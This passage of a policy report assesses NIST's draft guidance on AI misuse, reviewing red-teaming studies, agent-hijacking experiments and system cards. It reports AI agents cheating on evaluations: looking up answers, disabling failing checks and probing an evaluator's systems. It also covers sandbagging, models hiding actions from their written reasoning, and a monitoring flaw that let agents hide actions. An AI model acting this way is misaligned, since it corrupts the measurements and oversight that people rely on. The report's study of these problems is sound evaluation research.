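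Defenders of voluntary guidance can cite the US institute's more than 40 evaluations as evidence that companies test and disclose without compulsion. Critics can cite the months that some victims waited for news. Neither is evidence of how often each developer follows the recommendations. Even if most developers do, a law might still be worthwhile, because a single careless release by one that doesn't could do great harm.

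Voluntary guidance could gain force without a new federal duty. Customers could require it in contracts, courts could treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires, and legislatures could refer to it in statutes. If this happens often, companies already have reasons to comply, and a new federal duty would add less. But NIST would then have to write more precisely, because developers could have to defend themselves in court over vague recommendations they can otherwise ignore.

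## Whether the recommended tests measure the risk

Researchers have begun to check how well tests of AI models work. Their results bear on red teaming, benchmark evaluations and uplift studies, the three methods that NIST relies on most in NIST AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse. A worrying result from any of these methods usually deserves more trust than a reassuring one, with an important exception when models cheat.

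### What a result can prove

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but they can't infer from a failure that it would also fail with different prompts, tools or time limits.

One example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a hacking benchmark. A project called Naptime later gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. This is good evidence for NIST's advice on elicitation. But it weakens NIST's advice that developers can stop after quick automated tests if the results show that a capability is missing, because a developer that saw the 5% result might well have stopped.

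Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, conclude that current methods can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They accept that tests could in principle assess misuse, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. A developer has some advantages, because it can test a version without safeguards and retrain it for the dangerous task, but it loses them once someone steals or publishes the weights. A reassuring result is therefore decent evidence about what an amateur could do with a closed model, but poor evidence about what a foreign intelligence agency could do with an open one.

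Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make a similar argument about safeguards in *Security practices in AI development*. Testers see only a limited sample of a model's responses, which can't guarantee how it will respond in future. Most product tests have this limit, and NIST doesn't claim that its practices guarantee anything. But the limit matters more for a model's safeguards than for a car's performance in a crash test, because attackers deliberately look for the model's weakest point.

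| Method | What a worrying result shows | What a reassuring result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The safeguards fail against a team with this skill, time and access | This team found no way through in the time it had |
| Capability benchmark | The model can do these tasks, unless it cheated | The model failed with these prompts, tools and attempts |
| Uplift study | The model probably helped people like the participants | Any help was too small for a study of this size to detect |

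### Red teaming before the guidance

When President Biden told NIST to write guidelines on red teaming in 2023, companies were already using the term for very different activities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises from that period, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, and a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. Some teams consisted of experts, some of paid members of the public, and some of other language models.

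Two of the reports described red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the easiest harms to produce, so they may not have tried harder attacks. Only three of the six developers published examples of the harmful behavior their teams found, and none gave the full cost.

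These findings support NIST's current request for records of each exercise. The exercises also support red teaming itself, because in all six the teams found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend withholding a model because it has conflicting interests, while an external team usually lacks the power to insist. But the six exercises are a small sample, and an unrepresentative one because researchers found them through public reports. The models were also much weaker than today's, so releasing them may have been the right decision.

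Academic research was just as varied. Feffer and colleagues found that 69 of 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaks dealt only with "dissentive" risks, harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. The researchers thought this was the wrong balance. However, they classed instructions for building a bomb as a disputed harm, which NIST would surely reject.

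When NIST asked for advice on red teaming in December 2023, companies and civil society groups both wanted a clearer definition, and Google complained that people used the term as a "catch-all". They disagreed about when to involve outsiders. Google thought NIST should require or recommend external red teams only where necessary and technologically feasible, and Intel wanted to start with technical experts and bring in specialists as needed. Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted independent testers or people from outside the industry involved.

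The six exercises don't settle whether NIST was right to give independence less weight in its second draft. A fair test would give an internal and an external team the same model, time and access, and compare what they found.

### Attacks that adapt and repeat

There is much better evidence on how much effort a red team should put in. In January 2025 the US institute, then called US AISI and now CAISI, published an experiment on *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent carries them out. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* is CAISI's current version of the report.

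The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, travel services, chat channels and bank accounts. They chose an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was one of the best at resisting known attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time.

US AISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and tested them on another. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated settings the team had not designed them for.

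A company that relied on the original test would have concluded that its agent resisted about nine attacks in ten. The experiment therefore supports NIST's recommendation to match the attacker's skill, time and knowledge of the model. It also weakens the case for using a fixed set of known attacks as evidence that safeguards work. Testers can use such a set to check that a developer has fixed old problems, but they still have to look for new ones.

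When the testers repeated each attack, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had been independent with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. The actual rate was lower because some tasks were much harder than others, and repetition helps little with a task the agent nearly always refuses. For the same reason, the earlier phishing example, in which three independent attempts raised a criminal's chance of success from 40% to 78%, probably overstates the benefit of trying again.

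Average success rates also leave out how much damage each successful attack would do. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task's results separately, since even a low success rate for the ransom task would matter more than a high one for the email. NIST's threat profiles serve the same purpose.

The experiment covered one model, which is now old, but a much larger study has since shown that other models have the same problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies helped analyze the results. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

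Whether any of so many attempts succeeded is a poor measure of a model's safety. If the 250,000 attempts were spread evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000, and a model that failed once would be far safer than one that failed a thousand times. The models did differ sharply in robustness, and more capable ones were not consistently harder to hijack. Developers should therefore disclose the number of attempts as well as whether any succeeded.

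The contest also showed that attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. This supports NIST's suggestion that developers share red-team results, because a company with weak safeguards could learn a lot from attacks that defeated a rival's stronger ones.

If red teams always succeed eventually, the time they take is a better measure than whether they succeed. The UK institute timed its search for a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, the institute could still bypass every system it tested, but the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. A search that long would discourage a casual user but not a criminal gang.

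### Agents that cheat

A model that scores well on a benchmark may have found a way to pass without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, November 2025) describes how CAISI searched transcripts of its past evaluations for such cases. CAISI used language models to read the transcripts, and people then checked every case of successful cheating.

It found that agents sometimes obtained the answer instead of working it out. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found solutions online in three cases and o3, another OpenAI model, in one. Agents also sometimes satisfied the automated grader without solving the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks this way, once by switching off the check that was failing.

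Five cases of cheating in 498 would change a score by only one percentage point. But the cheating was more concentrated on CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a known security flaw in a server. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic found the same loopholes in several of the 15 tasks CAISI used. With so few tasks, each false success could raise the score by up to seven percentage points.

Attempts were much more common than successes. In one comparison, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret answer to a Cybench puzzle, but CAISI found no correct guesses.

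Some of this was the evaluators' fault, because CAISI had not told the models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions, and on CVE-Bench it had banned research that a human expert would normally do. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the institute has since rewritten its rules, taken coding tests offline and limited which websites agents can visit in hacking tests. An offline test is harder to cheat on but may understate what the model could do for a criminal with internet access.

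The UK institute found cheating attempts in every model it examined in 2026. For UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor read the records of hacking tests and looked for actions that were against the rules or outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Test runs with attempted cheating |
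|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about three percentage points either way, so the differences among the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

The UK institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. That seems to conflict with research by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, which NIST cites. Those researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to pass without cheating and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings may be right, because the UK institute counted attempts while the other researchers could count successes, and a more capable model may simply succeed more often when it tries to cheat.

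A setup error made one UK test impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. Checking that a task is solvable is therefore a safety precaution as well as a way to keep scores accurate.

Asking the models what they had done didn't work well, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions in question, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of them in 40% of cases.

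Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts of what the agent did. That is a good reason for CAISI to make releasing transcripts a standard practice, rather than the "emerging practice" it is in NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on benchmarks. UK AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the transcripts too.

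### One model, three answers

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

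Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. R&D World reports what happened to the estimate under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

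The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

A simple pass rate would have changed less. Suppose the bank's model in the earlier example solved 150 of 200 tasks, 20 of them by looking up the answers. Its score would be 65% if the bank counted those 20 as failures, 72% if it left them out, and 75% if it counted them as successes. METR's estimate is more sensitive because it depends heavily on how a model does on the longest tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed most of the evidence on several of those tasks.

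None of the three rules is right for every purpose. If a model copied an answer from a website, counting it as a success would exaggerate the model's ability to solve new problems, but counting it as a failure could understate that ability, because the model might have solved the problem without the answer. If a model broke into the grading system, it failed the task but demonstrated a hacking skill that a criminal would value, so an evaluator worried about misuse should record the break-in separately.

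CAISI's advice doesn't settle how to score attempts in which the model cheats. It suggests discarding them when cheating is rare and marking them as failures when it is common. For Sol, that choice changed the estimate from 71 hours to 11.3. Evaluators need to choose a rule before they see the results, for the same reason that the Center for AI Policy wants companies to set risk limits in advance. Evaluators should also publish the result under the other rules, as METR did.

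METR (2026) also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Canada's institute would want a reader to know this. A reader can't tell what else METR might have written without that requirement, though the approval doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they were not flattering.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

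Even an accurate score can hide how inconsistent an agent is. Princeton University's comments on 800-2 were based on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and 12 measures of reliability. The researchers ran each task five times, and also reworded instructions, changed the format of data and introduced technical faults.

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with a real fault, such as a service that didn't respond, but failed when someone rephrased a request. Most couldn't predict which tasks they were likely to get wrong. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they tested agents on only a few benchmarks.

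The Princeton researchers support the advice in CAISI's draft of 800-2 to report uncertainty, but suggest that the draft gives too little weight to repeated attempts. CAISI presents the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, while the researchers think evaluators should always run each task several times. They also want the final version to include tests with reworded prompts and to make reliability one of its principles for designing evaluations.

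A developer may have to treat an agent as dangerous even if it is too unreliable for customers. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It would succeed five times in a row only 17% of the time, so a hospital couldn't leave it to work alone. But it would succeed at least once in five attempts more than 99% of the time, and a hacker may need only one success.

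### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens the validity of red teaming and benchmarks because a model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. Similarly, the speeds recorded by a speed camera are a poor guide to normal speeds if drivers slow down for the camera.

The error could make the risk look smaller or larger than it is. A model might refuse a malicious request because it looks like a test, which would make the safeguards seem stronger than they are. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. But a model that thinks the situation isn't real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. For instance, the agent that applied for a Social Security number in the third joint exercise might have behaved better in real life, or the same.

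Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model obeys 10% of malicious requests when it thinks they are real and 2% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, evaluators will measure 6%. They could throw out every transcript in which the model mentions being tested, but if it mentions this in only half of the tests it recognizes, the measured rate would rise only to about 7%.

The UK findings on cheating suggest that models could often recognise a test without saying so. If they often leave prohibited actions out of their written reasoning, they may also leave out a suspicion that they are being tested. The International Network's advice to report any sign of recognition is sensible, but a report of no signs is weak evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

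Barnett and Thiergart discuss two possible remedies. Evaluators can retrain a model so that it shows its full ability, but they need examples of the right answer, which don't exist for skills that no human has. They can also create situations in which the model could apparently do harm without being caught. If it does harm, they have learned something important, but if it behaves well, it may be trustworthy or may have recognized the test.

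Evaluators could also run the same tasks in two versions, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible, and compare the results. A large difference would show that the test's appearance matters. No difference would be less informative, because the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

The guidance has a clear gap on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behavior, has asked NIST to support work on methods for dealing with it in agents. Until such methods exist, developers have to treat good behavior in a test as an upper estimate of how safe the model is, at least where the model could have detected the test.

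### What a laboratory trial found

Benchmarks and red teams test the model, but marginal risk depends on what people can do with it. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a study of whether help from such models makes novices better at laboratory work.

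The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models, in what they call the largest public trial of its kind. They registered their plan in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and fixed their statistical methods before learning who was in which group. These precautions make it hard to choose whichever analysis gives the most favorable result.

Four of the 77 participants with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

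The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show that the models were useless. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates that runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. An improvement of 7 points would have doubled the success rate. The trial rules out a very large benefit for novices like these, but not a benefit large enough to worry a biosecurity official.

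The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. With their actual group sizes, they could expect to detect only a rise to about 22% or more, over three times the original rate. Success on individual steps can be measured more precisely because more people complete them, but it is a less direct measure of the danger.

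The trial supports NIST's view that uplift studies are generally more reliable than expert opinion about a model's answers. Judging the models by their benchmark scores would probably have led people to expect a bigger effect. The trial also shows why NIST wants groups large enough to rule out a worrying difference, and how expensive that would be. NIST's suggestion to look at the best performers is even harder to follow with only four of them.

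The age of the models also limits the result. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By June, OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6. Under NIST's method of comparing a new model with one already studied, a reassuring result applies to weaker models but not to stronger ones. People may also have become better at using chatbots since the trial. So the trial is some evidence that a model from 2025, or a weaker one published today, does not give novices an enormous advantage, but it can't establish this for the models companies are releasing now.

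Developers can't run a 640-person trial for every new model. They could run one on an important model, repeat smaller parts of it as models improve, and run another full trial when the smaller ones show a clear change. To do this, they would need to know how large an effect is worth detecting and how soon a result goes out of date. In its misuse draft, NIST lets each developer decide how large a difference is worrying. CAISSI's draft on uplift would be a good place to address both.

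## Whether developers test and disclose as recommended

The leading AI developers already do much of what NIST's misuse draft recommends. They red-team their models, give government institutes early access to them, and publish system cards. It is much harder to show that the guidance is the reason, since OpenAI, for one, started before NIST had written any.

### Practices older than the guidance

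*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the company's use of outside red teams to 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. This was the year before President Biden told NIST to write guidelines on red teaming. Early testers found that they could get around DALL-E's block on sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", words for things that look like what the filter forbids. OpenAI strengthened its defenses before release.

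Companies also influenced government. Ahmad and colleagues write that methods developed by laboratories such as OpenAI partly informed NIST's task. OpenAI has an interest in presenting itself as a source of official guidance, but the dates are consistent with its account.

The advice on disclosure is also similar. In November 2024, between NIST's two drafts, Ahmad and colleagues suggested that developers might disclose which versions of a model they tested and when, what subjects the tests covered, the testers' backgrounds, and some examples that affected decisions. NIST asks for much the same in its second draft. A system card with these details could therefore reflect NIST's advice, the company's own practice, or both.

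NIST's influence would be easier to measure by studying a recommendation that went beyond common practice, such as its request that developers compare their past risk predictions with what happened. If several companies began publishing such comparisons soon after the second draft, and cited it, that would be good evidence of NIST's influence. Companies that disclosed very little before 2024 would also be more informative than OpenAI, because their earlier habits could not explain new disclosures.

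### The testing agreements

The US institute can influence developers more directly by testing their models and telling them what it finds. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, about five weeks after the first misuse draft. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to major new models. The agreements cover testing before and after release. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they are not legally binding.

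Besides scoring the models, the institute planned to work with its UK counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*.

CAISI entered agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Companies kept sharing models after President Trump revoked the order behind the original guidance, which suggests that this sharing doesn't depend on the guidance.

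Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. If they all took place after the first agreements, that is about two a month, a respectable pace for a small office. But CAISI did not say in its announcement how many came before a model's release or whether any led a developer to change something, so the total does not show whether the evaluations made models safer.

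Companies can also withdraw access that they give voluntarily. The American center had no permanent legal standing when it announced the new agreements, as Tom's Hardware noted, and bills to make it permanent had not passed. In September 2026, the technology journalist Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

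This may not have been the companies' choice. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked for the American review to come first, "because they're American companies". A British institute can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests or the developers' willingness to take part.

Any break was short, at least with OpenAI. In November the company included results from the UK institute in its system card for GPT-6.2, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

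### A finding that changed a product

The clearest public case of an institute's test changing a product is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The UK institute rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

OpenAI made a version available to the public anyway and relied on safeguards to keep the hacking abilities from most users. The model was supposed to refuse worrying requests unless they came from someone the company had vetted. The institute's red-teamers tested these safeguards and found a universal jailbreak in six hours.

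OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside red teams had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test that version. The public therefore has only the company's word that the fix worked.

The case is good evidence of influence because a named party found a specific flaw and the developer made a change before release. However, the influence came through testing and would probably have happened even if NIST had never published a draft.

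The OpenAI case also exposes a gap in NIST's guidance, which advises developers that add safeguards late to consider repeating the red-team exercise. OpenAI could say that it did so, but the guidance doesn't ask that the team that found the flaw check the repair. That team would usually be the best choice, since it knows how the first attack worked and which variations might still succeed. If it had quickly broken the new safeguards, that would have shown they were unsound, although a second six-hour attempt that failed would not have proved them sound.

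Transformer's editor argued that no developer should decide whether such a model is safe to release. A more modest remedy would be for testing agreements to give the institute a few days to examine the final version. That would take the developer some time, which is probably why a voluntary agreement is unlikely to guarantee it.

### What a system card records

Practice 4.2 of NIST's misuse draft lists the records a developer should keep of each red-team exercise. NIST doesn't ask the developer to publish all of them, but an outsider needs most of them to judge the result.

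OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes two jailbreak tests that the company ran itself. Both targeted the main model without the extra filters that protect the finished product. The first used a fixed set of hostile prompts written by other AI models. In the second, automated attackers could read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns. The table compares OpenAI's section on these tests with NIST's list.

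| Record in Practice 4.2 | What OpenAI reports about the two tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Biology, violence and cybersecurity for the fixed prompts; harmful requests in general for the adaptive attacks | Disclosed |
| Goal | Get the model to give unsafe help | Disclosed |
| Team and expertise | Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red; the adaptive ones came out of internal red-team exercises | Partly disclosed |
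| Resources | Number of attempts in the adaptive test | Partly disclosed |
| Access | The main model, without production safeguards | Disclosed |
| Time | Number of attempts, not hours | Partly disclosed |
| Result | Refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals; success rates by number of attempts | Disclosed |

OpenAI does well on most of NIST's list. It does less well on some items partly because NIST had human testers in mind. NIST asks developers to report the testing team's expertise, so that readers can compare it with an attacker's, and the team's view of the outcome, which a program can't supply. For automated attackers, the equivalent would be evidence of how often they succeed where skilled people do, and vice versa.

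The choice of attacks also affects what the results mean. The fixed prompts came from attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models' low scores were to be expected, as OpenAI acknowledges. Astra may have scored higher partly because the prompts were not designed to defeat it. To guard against a related problem, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

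The adaptive test is more convincing because the attackers could adapt their attacks to Astra. OpenAI also scored it strictly, counting the model as successful only if it resisted all of a given number of attempts. The US institute's hijacking experiment supports this kind of testing.

A low failure rate per attempt can still leave a high risk over many attempts. OpenAI reports that resistance to *indirect prompt injection*, the technique behind agent hijacking, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 at the lower rate would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower, but the risk matters for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day.

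Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from two days earlier, raises a different difficulty because the two names refer to one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If a red team failed against Fable, that would be evidence about those safeguards, while a high score by Mythos on a hacking test would be evidence of what someone might do if the safeguards failed. NIST asks developers to report how safeguards differ between ways of accessing a model, and Anthropic does so at the start of its summary.

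### Bad news in the cards

Recent OpenAI cards include unfavorable test results, which a developer could leave out and still fill in every item on NIST's list. In its card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI described a simulation based on its own employees' coding tasks. In about one in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. Transformer reported that OpenAI said this happened more often than with earlier models.

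The Astra card also includes findings that a company seeking only to reassure customers would have had good reason to omit. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

OpenAI has also corrected the card. A dated log at the top lists changes on September 9, 22 and 29. In one, the company revised its scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. In another, it added that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. NIST recommends regular updates, and a dated log makes them more useful because critics can see what the developer used to claim.

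Outside testers sometimes contradict the developer. OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's reading of the model's card. Of the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. OpenAI published all three sets of results, but readers who saw only the company's own would have been less worried than the evidence justified.

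thezvi suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and held back. That is a guess, and the testers may simply have measured different skills. Either way, the disagreement supports NIST's advice to involve people from outside the company, and it is a warning against relying on a card that has only one set of results for a dangerous capability.

Researchers have to score many companies against the same criteria to see how the industry as a whole behaves, because individual cards can't show this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 audit in which leading companies met, on average, only 25% of the criteria on evaluation and policy enforcement. No company had published reproducible tests of its safeguards.

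The audit is too old to describe current practice, but it can serve as a baseline because it predates both drafts of the misuse guidance. A rise in the average since then would not by itself show that NIST's guidance had an effect, because laws, customers and public pressure could also have caused it. The evidence would be stronger if companies had improved most on the items that NIST recommends and little on the others.

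### Researchers without permission

Every test described so far had the developer's consent. Outside researchers can also test a released model without permission, but most companies' terms of service forbid the prompts they would need to use. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will write phishing emails has to ask for them, and to the company that request looks the same as a criminal's.

Longpre and 22 colleagues wrote that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can end other projects that depend on it. The group said fear of suspension or a lawsuit leads some researchers to study less serious flaws, share findings only with close contacts, or wait until someone else has taken the risk.

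In March 2024, four months before NIST's first draft, "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies offer a *legal safe harbor*, which protects researchers from lawsuits, and a *technical safe harbor*, which protects their accounts from suspension. NIST's Practice 6.4 covers both.

The legal promise is the easier one to make. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts. The department's policy also covers only security flaws, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect research into any behavior that a company's policy prohibits, such as hateful or biased output.

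The technical promise is harder to keep because an automated filter can't distinguish researchers from criminals, who would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies or, failing that, give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal. The first option is better for independence. Some companies already give selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues worried that these programs favor people who have connections inside the company or share its views.

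The evidence of harm to research is suggestive, but it comes from informal conversations among the 23 researchers and their colleagues, so nobody knows how many projects people abandoned. There is stronger evidence that independent testing is valuable. Outsiders have found, for example, that safeguards can fail in less widely used languages, and that customers could remove safeguards undetected by retraining a model through the company's own service. A pre-release red team with limited time might easily miss such problems.

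### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026 some developers promised outside evaluators much more access than a safe harbor would provide. Anthropic pledged to give them the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed, and Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From July 21 to August 11, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on company devices that never left the building.

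The two researchers found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. As with GPT-5.5, the people who found the flaws had not verified the fixes.

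OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed. The evaluators agreed to these terms but said they expected more openness in future.

On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors and presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

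| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
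| Goodfire | The models' inner workings, to help monitor and correct training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment resembles a British safety case. It will examine four claims, each of which can be disputed separately: that training did not reward models for subverting the company's safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke such behavior, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

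The publication terms are better than they were in the summer. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo may also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

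Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have declined. Canada's institute would want Goodfire to disclose this next to any results it publishes.

thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the announcement a retreat from the pledge. They had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. They may hold a grudge, but they also know what an employee can see.

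None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as Amodei had proposed. OpenAI can reply that these assessments are first steps, since it plans a second one with Transluce in early 2027, with deeper access, and has provisionally agreed to a broader review of its monitoring by METR. It may also be right that it has met the accord, which came 17 days after Altman's pledge and is less demanding. OpenAI did not mention the pledge when it announced the agreements.

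## How voluntary guidance gains legal and commercial force

NIST can't penalize a company for ignoring its recommendations, but states, customers, courts and foreign regulators can give them legal or commercial force. Some have already done so, though mostly with documents other than NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse.

### Promises a company has to keep

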